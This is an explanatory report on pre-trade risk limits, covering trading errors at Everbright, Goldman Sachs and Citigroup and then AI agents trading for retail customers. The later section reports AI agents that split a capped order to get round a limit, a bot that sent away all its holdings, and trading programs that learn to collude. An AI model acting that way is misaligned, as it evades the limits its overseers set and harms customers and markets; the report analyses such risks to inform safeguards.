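All three designs stop a firm's trading, but none closes the positions it has already taken. If the NYSE and the other venues had disconnected Knight at 9:35, Knight would still have held up to about $740 million of unwanted positions, and prices could have moved against it while it closed them.

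A firm blocked by the NYSE cannot sell shares there to reduce its position, because the exchange rejects all of its new orders. Edge told Markets Media that shutting down safely takes several steps in the right order. One solution is to block only the faulty desk and let another desk sell the shares, which works on the NYSE if the desks have separate identifiers and the firm as a whole has not passed its limit. Otherwise, the firm can ask another broker to trade for it or sell everything to one buyer at a discount, as Knight reportedly did on the evening of its loss.

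An exchange could in theory close the positions automatically, but this would send large orders into a market that the original fault had already distorted. An automatic program also could not distinguish mistaken positions from intended ones. A market maker may want to keep some of its shares as a hedge, and selling them would increase its risk. Someone at the firm has to sort out which trades it meant to make, and that can take much longer than stopping the orders.

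## Errors that got past the limits after 2012

Large mistaken orders kept reaching stock markets after Knight's loss. In August 2013, Everbright Securities in Shanghai and Goldman Sachs in New York made such errors within four days of each other. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of shares entered an order worth $444 billion. All three firms had preset limits that could have prevented at least part of the damage.

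### Everbright Securities, 16 August 2013

Everbright, one of China's largest brokers, had a department that traded with the firm's own money. One of its strategies used an exchange-traded fund (ETF), a fund whose units trade like a stock. When the units cost more than the shares behind them, a trader can profit by buying the shares, exchanging them for units and selling the units, as Ouyang Liangyi explains in *光大乌龙指*, an essay on the error. The opportunity can disappear within moments, so a program sends the orders.

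Everbright's trader had a limit of 80 million yuan that day, which a reviewer entered before trading began. The trader sent three groups of orders in the morning, none worth more than 2 million yuan. At 11:05:08, the program that created orders produced 26,082 unexpected orders within two seconds. These figures come from Everbright's own report, reproduced in Zhang Qiang's *内部控制与风险管理缺陷及其防控对策*, a university teaching case.

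The orders totaled 23.4 billion yuan, almost 300 times the day's limit. A second program, which sent the orders to the exchange, should have checked them against the money available, but it did not do so effectively for market orders, which trade immediately at the best prices on offer. The average order was worth about 900,000 yuan, so a working check would have blocked everything after the first 90 or so. At the average rate over those two seconds, sending those 90 orders would have taken less than a hundredth of a second.

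Exchange rules limited the damage. Shanghai stocks could not rise more than 10 percent in a day, and the exchange filled Everbright's orders only at the five best prices on offer and cancelled the rest. These rules probably explain much of the gap between the 23.4 billion yuan of orders and the 7.27 billion yuan that traded. The main index rose 5.96 percent in about two minutes, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16*.

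The exchange's surveillance staff identified Everbright's account at 11:06 and telephoned the firm at 11:07, but the managers they reached were out of the office or knew too little to explain. According to Everbright, its trader noticed the problem at about the same time, cancelled orders in bulk and shut down the program. The headline of Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013) instead describes the firm cutting the power. In either account, people acted about two minutes after the program had sent its orders, which took two seconds.

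The Shanghai Stock Exchange accepted all the orders because each one met its rules on price and size. It also could not tell a broker's own orders from orders from the broker's customers as they arrived. The exchange argued that 7 billion yuan of trades from one program looked much like 100,000 customers spending 70,000 yuan each in its system.

#### The hedge that became an offence

The trades stood because Chinese law did not allow changes to trades made under the exchange's rules, and cancellation would have hurt investors who had sold at the higher prices. Shanghai did not allow same-day resale, so investors who bought during the spike could not sell those shares until the next trading day.

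That afternoon, Everbright exchanged some of its shares for ETF units, sold the units and bet against the market with index futures. By the time it explained the error to the public at 14:19, it had made 87.2 million yuan, according to CNNMoney's *China Everbright fined for insider trading* (2013). The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) ruled that this was insider trading, because Everbright knew why prices had jumped and other investors did not.

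According to press reports that Zhang repeats, Everbright's own rules called for traders to hedge after a system fault. A procedure for exiting unwanted positions therefore has to cover disclosure too. Asian Legal Business reported that Yang Jianbo, who ran the department, sued the CSRC over his punishment and lost.

#### Whose limit it was

The outside company that supplied the order-sending program told a Chinese news site that its only role was to carry out Everbright's strategy. The CSRC blamed "program call errors and quota control failure", in a statement quoted in WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*. The regulator's first findings identified no human error, according to a summary by NAFMII (2013), a Chinese financial industry association.

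Everbright's account of the software may be unreliable, because Zhang repeats a report that investigators found the firm's programmers had altered its order system that night. But the regulator and the firm agreed that the 80 million yuan limit had not worked.

### Goldman Sachs, 20 August 2013

Goldman had just installed software to match its own options orders with its customers' orders. A configuration error turned orders that should have waited for a match into live orders priced at $1. Traders quote option prices per share, and a contract typically covers 100 shares, so selling a $5 option for $1 loses $400 per contract.

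The SEC (2015) found that Goldman sent about 16,000 mispriced orders to options exchanges in less than an hour. Goldman had two controls that could have caught many of them:

- **A price check.** Goldman allowed a much wider range of prices before the market opened than during regular hours. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Goldman Sachs Neither Admits Nor Denies, to Pay $7 Million to Settle*, the regular range would have stopped thousands of the $1 orders.
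- **A limit on the rate of messages.** Goldman's systems automatically shut off outgoing options orders when the rate passed a set level. These blocks worked, and an employee lifted several of them.

The employee worked in Mission Control, the unit that monitored the bank's trading systems. He believed he had the authority to lift the blocks, and nobody objected, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). The SEC found that Goldman had not properly communicated its policies on the blocks.

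Knight's staff had no instruction to disconnect a faulty system. At Goldman, a computer had already disconnected the system, but staff had no instruction on who could reconnect it. Goldman's orders also went out before regular trading began, so staff could have left the blocks in place and investigated while few of the orders could trade.

About 1.5 million contracts, covering 150 million shares, traded within minutes of the market opening, while Goldman was trying to cancel its orders. The exchanges then cancelled or repriced many of the trades, because a price of $1 was obviously wrong for many of the options. Otherwise, Goldman might have lost as much as $500 million. The exchanges cancelled or repriced few of Knight's trades, which were mostly at normal prices.

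### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Two UK regulators fined Citigroup's London broker in May 2024, and each published a detailed account of the broker's error, titled *Final Notice* (2024). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises large banks.

A client had asked Citigroup to sell futures on a world stock index. To hedge part of the resulting exposure, a trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket, a group of orders sent together. The order-entry screen had separate fields for the basket's value and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. At about $7,684 a unit, this created a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 stocks.

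The trader then checked a field that normally showed the basket's value. A price feed was down, so the software used a price of minus 1 and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a $58 million sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

#### Seven hundred and eleven warnings

At 8:56 a.m. the system displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up box, with only the first 18 visible. Reading them all at one a second would have taken almost 12 minutes. Sixty-five were hard blocks, and the rest were soft blocks.

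The most useful warning was the soft one for baskets worth more than $100 million, but because price data was missing, it gave no total and read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and chose to override them without scrolling down. A final confirmation box then showed the correct value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

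The hard blocks rejected only orders in single stocks that were worth more than $2 billion or were for more than 200 million shares. The rest of the basket continued to CitiSmart, the system that carried out the trades:

| Stage | What stopped orders | Orders left | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket entered | | 349 | $444 billion |
| Order-entry system | Hard blocks rejected 58 | 291 | $196 billion |
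| Arrival in CitiSmart | Missing data and closed markets stopped 7 | 284 | $189 billion |
| During trading | Four automatic controls suspended 242 | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| 9:10:30 a.m. | The trader cancelled the rest | 0 | $0 |

CitiSmart also spread each sale over the rest of the day, so it never offered the whole $189 billion at once. Even so, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes and lost $48 million, almost as much as the trader had meant to sell.

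An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4 percent within five minutes. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Citi fined £62mil after UK trader triggered 2022 flash crash* (2024), Bloomberg reported that the fall wiped out €300 billion of market value at one point. The FCA wrote that the fall coincided with Citigroup's sales but did not estimate how much of the drop they caused.

#### Who was watching

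The trader found the error at 9:07 on a risk screen, which showed a rapidly growing short position instead of a long one. Cancelling the basket took several attempts.

The desk that normally monitored these trades was on leave and had passed the job to a team that usually watched clients' orders. That team did not escalate the 284 alerts CitiSmart sent about orders above $25 million. While prices fell, it telephoned other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why.

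A separate team watched for disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team e-mailed the substitute team at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later. The alerts, like Knight's 97 e-mails, did not help anyone stop the trades.

#### The limit New York already had

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since May 2013, and in May 2022 the limit was $4 billion. Citigroup had never added this limit to the London version of the software. The FCA concluded that the limit would have cancelled the whole basket.

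The soft basket limit triggered in London that morning even though missing price data kept it from displaying a total. A hard limit would probably have worked too, but only if it also treated an unknown total as a breach instead of letting unpriced baskets through.

Two other limits were looser than they had to be:

- Orders that went directly to an exchange could not exceed 95 percent of a stock's average daily volume. No such hard block applied to orders that went through CitiSmart's algorithms, and the FCA found that it would have stopped every order in the basket.
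- CitiSmart suspended sales of a stock when its price had moved 15 percent since the order arrived. The limit had been 5 percent until March 2020, when Citigroup raised it because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed it for the next two years. On 2 May 2022 it suspended only eight orders.

Within 11 days, Citigroup had introduced the $4 billion basket limit and the 95 percent volume limit in London, cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million, and returned the price control to 5 percent.

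The basket limit is still high for a desk that wanted to sell $58 million. It would allow a mistaken basket of $3.9 billion, almost three times what Citigroup sold on 2 May. Spread evenly over 349 stocks, that basket would average about $11 million a stock, far below the new per-stock limit. The other controls might slow it down, but the soft warnings would again work only if the trader read them.

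### Penalties after Knight

| Firm | Penalty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2013 | $12 million | Breaches of the Market Access Rule |
| Everbright, 2013 | 523 million yuan | Insider trading after the error |
| Goldman Sachs, 2015 | $7 million | Breaches of the Market Access Rule |
| Citigroup, 2024 | £27.8 million and £33.9 million | Weak trading controls |

The CSRC punished Everbright mostly for what it did after the error. The 523 million yuan consisted of the 87.2 million yuan profit and a fine of five times that amount. The regulator also banned four former executives from the securities industry for life, according to China Daily's *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright* (2013).

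Goldman paid a smaller penalty than Knight under the same rule, although Goldman's staff had lifted a working control. Even after a 30 percent discount for settling early, Citigroup's fines totaled about £62 million, more than its trading loss.

The Prudential Regulation Authority treated Citigroup's record as an aggravating factor because both the regulator and Citigroup's own auditors had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. An internal audit of electronic trading that June found that the firm could place only "Limited Assurance" on its key controls. Citigroup fixed most of the problems its reviews identified during those years, but London still had no hard basket limit when the trader made the mistake.

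The case against Citigroup was the authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the authority. The rules require firms to test their systems fully, but Citigroup had tested each system separately, without following an order from one to the next.

### How limits fail

FINRA described similar weaknesses in its 2026 oversight report, more than fourteen years after brokers first had to comply with the Market Access Rule. It did not name the firms or count them, so its findings show that the problems persist but not how common they are. The cases and FINRA's findings fall into four kinds, and one error can involve several of them:

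| | No working limit | Limit set too high | Person overrode it | Limits not added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Account limit had no link to orders | | | |
| Everbright | Daily limit missed market orders | | | Exchange checked each order separately |
| Goldman Sachs | | Price range before the open | Employee lifted the rate blocks | |
| Citigroup | No hard limit on baskets in London | $2 billion a stock, 15 percent price move | Trader dismissed 646 soft warnings | Single-stock limits let the basket through |

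#### No working limit

Everbright and Knight each had a limit that would have stopped its error if enforced, but both firms' systems could send orders without checking them against it. A manager would not have found this gap by asking only whether a limit existed.

A limit can also cover most orders but skip some. FINRA, for example, criticised price controls that exempted whole order types. The exempt orders can be the most dangerous. A market order has no price limit of its own, so it depends on the broker's checks more than most orders do, and the orders that got past Everbright's daily limit were market orders.

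FINRA recommends applying controls to all orders in all trading sessions. Goldman's price check would have worked much better if the firm had applied it to all orders sent before the market opened.

#### A limit set too high

Citigroup's hard limit for a single stock was 34 times the value of the whole basket the trader wanted to sell. FINRA found that some firms had set limits that were unreasonable for their business, both for their own trading desks and for large customers. It also found that some firms could not produce documents showing why they had chosen their limits.

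The missing documents matter because people easily forget why a limit was set. Citigroup had a good reason to raise its price control to 15 percent for the pandemic, but nobody had to say when that reason would end. A record of the reason, with a review date, would have given someone cause to lower the limit again.

#### A limit that a person overrode

One example occurred at Citigroup in May 2018, four years before the basket error. A client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares of one company to Citigroup, which involved buying and selling that many shares at the closing price. An exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit.

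The staff who handled rejections saw the purchase but not the matching sale, so they split the purchase into two smaller orders. The first, for 2 million shares, entered the closing auction with no price limit. The purchase pushed up the closing price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

The exchange's limit had stopped an order that could do harm by itself, but the staff treated the rejection as a technical obstacle. Splitting a large order is often legitimate, so a simple ban wouldn't work. But the staff should have found out why the order was so large before sending it again.

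Goldman's employee had a similar choice when the rate blocks tripped. FINRA recommends training traders on when they may release an order held by a soft control and how to request a temporary limit increase. The unapproved limit increases FINRA found are overrides of the same kind.

Citigroup let the trader who had made the mistake dismiss the warnings about it. A trader who believes an order is worth $58 million will tend to assume the warnings are routine. If Citigroup had required a second person to approve any basket above $100 million, that person would not have shared this belief and could have asked why the total was missing.

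#### Limits that nobody added up

A limit on each order does not cap the total. Citigroup's new limit of $250 million per stock would by itself allow a basket of 349 stocks to reach about $87 billion. Everbright's 26,082 orders were each small enough for the exchange to accept.

The firms that FINRA criticised for not adding up messages across connections had the same weakness.

#### Relying on someone else's tools

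Firms can buy pre-trade controls or use an exchange's, and FINRA found that some did so without checking the tools enough or without understanding how they worked. Others broke the Market Access Rule by letting an exchange or trading system set their financial limits without their own input.

Everbright's case shows the danger of assuming that a supplier's software will enforce a firm's limits, although US rules did not apply to it. Everbright had set a daily limit and evidently expected the software to enforce it, but the supplier considered itself responsible only for carrying out the strategy. Everbright might have found the gap by sending orders of each type above the limit to a test system.

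FINRA also recommends choosing in advance a substitute for any missing price data. Citigroup's software substituted minus 1 for the missing index price, which produced the figure that reassured the trader. Using the previous day's closing price instead would have shown a basket of about $444 billion.

### What the controls prevented

Citigroup's controls reduced the error. Hard blocks removed $248 billion of the $444 billion before CitiSmart received it, and later controls suspended orders worth $163 billion while they were trading. At least 226 of the 242 suspensions came from limits on the rate of messages, the kind of limit that Goldman's employee had lifted.

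It is much harder to estimate how much money the controls saved. CitiSmart would have spread the extra sales over the day, the trader might have noticed a larger position before 9:07, and the regulators did not publish when CitiSmart suspended each order. Scaling up the actual loss gives an unrealistic figure, because Citigroup could not have found buyers for the whole $444 billion basket in one day. It lost $48 million on $1.4 billion of sales, and at that rate selling the whole basket would have lost it about $15 billion.

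The strongest evidence for limits comes from cases where a regulator could compare the order with a specific figure. A $444 billion basket is more than a hundred times New York's $4 billion limit, so a working limit would have stopped it. Everbright's 80 million yuan limit would also have stopped its order if it had been working. These comparisons show what a limit would have done in each case, but not how often limits catch errors in general.

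Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many mistaken orders the limits stopped. If three large errors got through in a decade, the failure rate would be one percent if the limits had stopped 297 others, but 50 percent if they had stopped only three. The public record would look the same in both cases, because firms have little reason to announce mistakes they block. It is therefore unclear whether New York's basket limit has stopped any errors like London's since 2013.

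The public count of failures is also incomplete. The Shanghai Stock Exchange said that such errors happen every day and that only the large ones attract attention. Its monitoring system produced more than 100 alerts about abnormal trading a day, and staff passed on nearly 1,000 a year for further investigation. But many of those alerts concerned deliberate trading, so they cannot be used to count errors. Citigroup's $2.7 million loss in 2018 appeared in the regulator's 2024 notice only as background to a much larger mistake.

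Firms could supply some of the missing figures, since their systems can record every rejected order. They would have to separate real errors from false alarms, such as blocks on unusually large but correct orders. Citigroup's 711 warnings all came from one mistake, so counting warnings would also overstate the number of errors its controls caught.

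## Preset limits for AI trading agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that can plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In 2026 some agents place orders for ordinary investors. A preset limit stops an agent's oversized order just as it would stop one from a trader or a faulty router. But an agent can also misunderstand its customer and place a mistaken order that is well within every limit.

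### What agents do in markets

Professional firms have so far given agents little direct control over trading. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her 30 June speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. Her evidence was a review by a financial industry standards body, so it reflects what the firms themselves report.

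Seers, reporting on the speech for Reuters, cited a Cambridge survey in which 52 percent of finance firms already used agentic AI. That figure covers all uses, including customer service, so it does not measure how many firms let an agent send orders.

Retail brokers have gone further. On 27 May 2026 Robinhood, a US broker with 27.7 million customers, announced that customers could connect AI agents to trade shares for them. Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull also introduced AI trading tools this year. By early July, Robinhood's customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents, according to The Information. It found that most were experimenting and that some seemed to use the agents mainly for research. If each account held $5,000, a hypothetical figure, the total would be about $350 million, roughly a twentieth of the position Knight built in 45 minutes.

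Robinhood's customers connect their agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems use outside services. For example, a customer can ask an agent to rebalance a portfolio, and the agent sends the orders through this connection.

Charles Schwab is more restrictive. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, told analysts on 14 October that the firm was blocking unauthorised agents that tried to log in as clients. Pan (2026) reported in *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk* that Schwab plans its own MCP connection, which would let outside agents read balances and research but not move money.

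An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer to the broker's systems. If agents use a separate connection, the broker knows which orders come from them and can set tighter limits on those orders.

### The safeguards retail customers get

Finder, a financial comparison website, reviewed the public terms of five platforms. A dash in the table means that Finder did not list that kind of safeguard, though the platform may still have it.

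| Platform | Separate account | Limits the customer can set | Approval or notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Yes | The amount deposited | A notification for every trade |
| Public | — | — | Customer approves each agent before it starts |
| SoFi (Composer) | — | Trading rules, which the customer can test on past data | — |
| Coinbase for Agents | Yes | Total capital, permitted assets, size of each trade | — |
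| Webull | No, the agent connects to the main account | — | — |

Coinbase's trade-size cap is the closest to a broker's usual pre-trade check. Robinhood's help page, *Agentic Trading overview*, describes no cap on the size of a single order. Robinhood's main protection is a separate account, the only one in which the agent can trade, although it can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts.

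The deposit limits total losses as long as no trade can lose more than it cost, but Robinhood warns customers that some complex options strategies can lose more. An agent can also lose a lot within that limit by trading too often. If it repeatedly buys and resells with the whole $5,000 and loses a tenth of a percent each time to the gap between bid and offer prices, it will have lost about $476 after 100 rounds.

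Robinhood customers can review an agent's orders before it sends them or let it trade without asking, and they can disconnect it at any time. But Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies may "be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Notifications are a form of post-trade monitoring and depend on the customer looking at the phone.

### Who bears a mistake

All five platforms place the risk of a bad investment decision on the customer. Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for every trade an agent places. At the launch, Robinhood (2026) stated that it does not control, supervise or audit outside agents. Webull accepts no liability for losses from AI-directed decisions, and Public makes the customer solely responsible for checking an agent's instructions before activating it.

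Customers cannot recover these losses from the Securities Investor Protection Corporation either. It covers up to $500,000 per customer when a brokerage fails and customers' assets are missing, but it does not cover losses from unintended trades.

These contracts determine whether the customer or the broker pays, but they do not remove the broker's duties to regulators. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) makes this point about Robinhood's terms. Under the Market Access Rule, the broker that sends an agent's order to an exchange still has to check it.

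That duty gives the customer little protection against small errors. The rule's financial limits exist mainly to keep a broker from taking on more exposure than it can bear, and a mistaken $3,000 order does not threaten the broker.

In June, Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee asked SEC chairman Paul Atkins to explain the agency's position on brokers' AI agents, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. Among other things, they asked whether a broker's obligations still apply when another company's AI places the trade. When Finder published its comparison, it had found no public reply from the SEC.

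In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warned that an agent with a badly designed goal could make decisions that harm investors. FINRA expects brokers to supervise AI tools under its existing rules, which apply to any technology. On 23 October the SEC said it would scrutinise financial firms' use of AI, but its stated aim was to protect against cyberattacks (Corso, 2026, *SEC To Check Firms' Preparedness For AI Cyberattacks*).

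### What a limit can check

An order from an agent reaches the broker's computer with the same details as any other, including the stock, the quantity and often a price. The checks on size, rate and exposure use only these details and the customer's earlier trading, so they work regardless of who or what wrote the order.

Preset limits cannot detect whether an order is what the customer meant. One sample instruction for agents on Robinhood's help page is to buy $100 of a made-up stock, ROAR, "every time the price decreases 2% or more in 1 day". Suppose a customer wants one purchase on any day when the price falls that far, but the agent checks the price every minute and buys each time it is still down at least 2 percent. If the price stays down that much for the last 300 minutes of the day, the agent tries to buy $30,000 of stock. The limits below are invented.

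| Check | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each order | $500 | All 300 orders pass |
| Order rate | 100 a second | All 300 pass |
| Identical orders within ten seconds | 3 | All 300 pass |
| Money in the agent's account | $5,000 | Stops after 50 orders |
| Daily spending on this instruction | $100 | Stops after 1 order |

The last limit works because the customer gives the instruction as a number. Knight could have checked its router's child orders against a parent order for an exact number of shares. AI agents often receive their instructions in words, and a program cannot check an order against those words until a person or another AI system has interpreted them.

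SoFi's Composer partly avoids this problem by having customers set trading rules in advance, since software can check an order against an exact rule. An AI system can still misinterpret a customer's idea when turning it into a rule. Testing the rule on past prices may reveal the mistake, for example by showing 300 purchases on a day when the customer expected one.

A spending cap does not stop an agent from buying the wrong company's stock if the order is small, such as $100. A list of permitted stocks would block some of these orders, but not if the wrong stock is also on the list.

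An agent may also respond to a rejected order differently from a simple program. If it is told to buy $8,000 of a stock and a $5,000 cap blocks the order, it may send two orders of $4,000. Citigroup's staff did the same thing with a rejected order in 2018. A limit on the day's total would still apply, provided the agent cannot change it.

Finder describes an error that a $100 limit on each payment could have stopped. On 22 February a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small tip in cryptocurrency to a stranger and instead sent all its holdings, which it valued at about a quarter of a million dollars. An OpenAI employee had built it days earlier with $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". Finder notes that nobody could have reacted in the seconds available, which argues for a preset limit rather than relying on a person.

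### A person in the loop

Breeden argued that relying on a person to take part in every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic". She expects the financial system to run more autonomously, faster and on a larger scale. Existing rules apply to any technology but were not written with autonomous agents in mind. She concluded that regulators may need more sophisticated ways to govern agents and assign responsibility, but did not say what these should be. The Bank is exploring the question with the FCA in a consortium of experts from finance, technology companies and universities. Seers called the speech a potential shift, since the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

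Her argument is strong for busy traders. An agent that sends one order every ten seconds produces 2,340 in a 6.5-hour trading day, and a person who spends 30 seconds on each would need 19.5 hours to approve them all. A reviewer could keep up only by approving orders without reading them, as Citigroup's trader did with most of 711 warnings. Her argument is weaker for a retail customer whose agent trades twice a week, because that customer can easily approve every order.

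The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has proposed an approach between approving everything and approving nothing. Its consultation report of 10 June, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), proposes 12 non-binding practices for financial institutions. They cover institutions' overall governance of AI and each stage of its use, and apply to all uses of AI in finance, including trading.

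The FSB published the final version on 15 October and strengthened the parts on agents. UA.News' *FSB strengthens agentic AI oversight recommendations* reports that it advised firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the amount of oversight should depend on how important and risky the use is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is.

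In trading, such a trigger would work as a soft block. A firm could let an agent place orders below $10,000 on its own but hold larger orders, and any order in a stock the agent has not traded before, until someone approves them.

The final report also removed a suggestion that firms treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". It warned instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals unexpectedly, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). Their behaviour can also change when they receive new tools or prompts, so a firm that gives a tested agent a new data source would need to test it again.

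GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, asked in its reply to the consultation that the practices and case studies in the FSB's text not become prescriptive rules. GFMA has an interest in this because its members would have to follow any such rules, but there is also a practical case for flexibility, since one approval threshold would not suit both a pension fund and a market maker.

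### Many agents selling together

Breeden also warned that agents might respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers and amplify price swings when markets are already under stress. Robinhood's list of compatible products includes Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, so many customers' agents may run on the same few models.

Suppose 20,000 agents at five brokers read the same news story, and each sells $4,000 of one stock within a minute, for a total of $80 million. Every order passes a $5,000 limit. Each broker sees $16 million of sales by customers who own the shares, which creates little credit risk. An exchange's kill switch measures one firm at a time, so it may not react. The exchanges' price bands would respond, because they follow the stock's price regardless of who is selling.

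In August 2007, one or more large funds that traded by statistical models had to sell quickly, and losses spread to other funds that held similar shares but had no formal connection to the sellers. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) treats this episode as the closest precedent for crowding among AI agents.

When they simulated two agents that crowd into similar trades, the risk of both suffering large losses at once rose from 39.2 to 79.3 percent. The data were entirely synthetic, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate how likely it is in a real market. Other simulations they review found that trading programs that learn by trial and error can settle into collusion without any instruction or communication, which a firm looking for evidence of intent would miss.

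Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Seers reported this as a measure under consideration, but in the speech it was one of several questions that the Bank's simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank could explore.

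A switch that stopped only agents would let other investors keep trading, but exchanges would have to know which orders came from agents. The switch would also stop agents that were buying, which could push prices down further.

### Was Knight's failure 98 percent likely?

Preset limits cost money and delay orders, so a firm needs some idea of how often its software fails. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a formula for this and apply it to Knight:

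```
expected loss = chance of failure
              x chance that a failure causes harm
              x average loss when harm occurs
```

In the formula, better testing reduces losses by lowering the first chance, and pre-trade controls do so by lowering the second. The distinction matters for AI agents because nobody can test every sentence a customer might type, but a broker can still limit the loss from a misunderstanding.

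For Knight, Srivastava and Sah used a loss of $440 million, a 0.9 chance of harm and a maximum exposure of $500 million. They solved for the missing number:

```
$440 million = chance of failure x 0.9 x $500 million
chance of failure = 440 / 450 = 0.98
```

One estimate, that each software deployment at Knight had a 98 percent chance of failing, seems far too high. At that rate, the chance of two successive releases both working would be one in 2,500, and Knight could hardly have handled a tenth of US share trading.

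The first line mistakenly treats Knight's $440 million loss as an expected loss. An expected loss is an average over all deployments, including those that went well, but the $440 million came from a single deployment that Srivastava and Sah chose because it went badly. The same reasoning would lead a family whose $300,000 house burned down to conclude that the fire had been almost certain.

Calculating an average requires knowing how many releases there were, and the SEC did not publish that number. The table below uses invented totals and assumes that only one release caused a loss:

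| Releases | Average loss per release | Chance of failure from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $440 million | 0.98 |
| 10 | $44 million | 0.098 |
| 100 | $4.4 million | 0.0098 |
| 1,000 | $440,000 | 0.00098 |

The published estimate is the first row, which treats the failed release as the only one Knight ever made.

The other two inputs are also weak. The formula requires the average loss when harm occurs, but the $500 million is an assumed maximum. A maximum of $1 billion would halve the answer to 0.49. The SEC's loss figure of over $460 million would raise it above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The 0.9 was originally a score for how automated Knight's trading was, and Srivastava and Sah reused it as the chance of harm. In a separate lending example, they give a system with the same score a 0.85 chance of harm, which would also put the answer for Knight above 1.

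The estimate that better oversight would have cut Knight's expected loss by 83 percent restates an assumption that oversight would lower the chance of harm from 0.9 to 0.15. The 0.98 appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

The 0.98 chance of failure does matter when a firm decides how much to spend on oversight. With the other figures unchanged, the better oversight saves about $368 million per release if the chance is 0.98, and about $368,000 if it is 0.00098. An oversight system that costs $5 million a year pays for itself with one release in the first case, but needs about 14 releases a year in the second.

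Srivastava and Sah present Knight as an illustration and leave testing the framework to future work. They write that researchers need deployment counts to calculate incident rates, as well as records of failures caught before they did harm, but their own estimate for Knight uses neither.

Brokers could estimate how often AI agents misunderstand their customers and how many of those mistakes preset limits stop. According to Finder, Robinhood's support staff can compare the instruction a customer gave with what the agent did. A broker could make this comparison for a random sample of agents' orders, including the ones its limits rejected.
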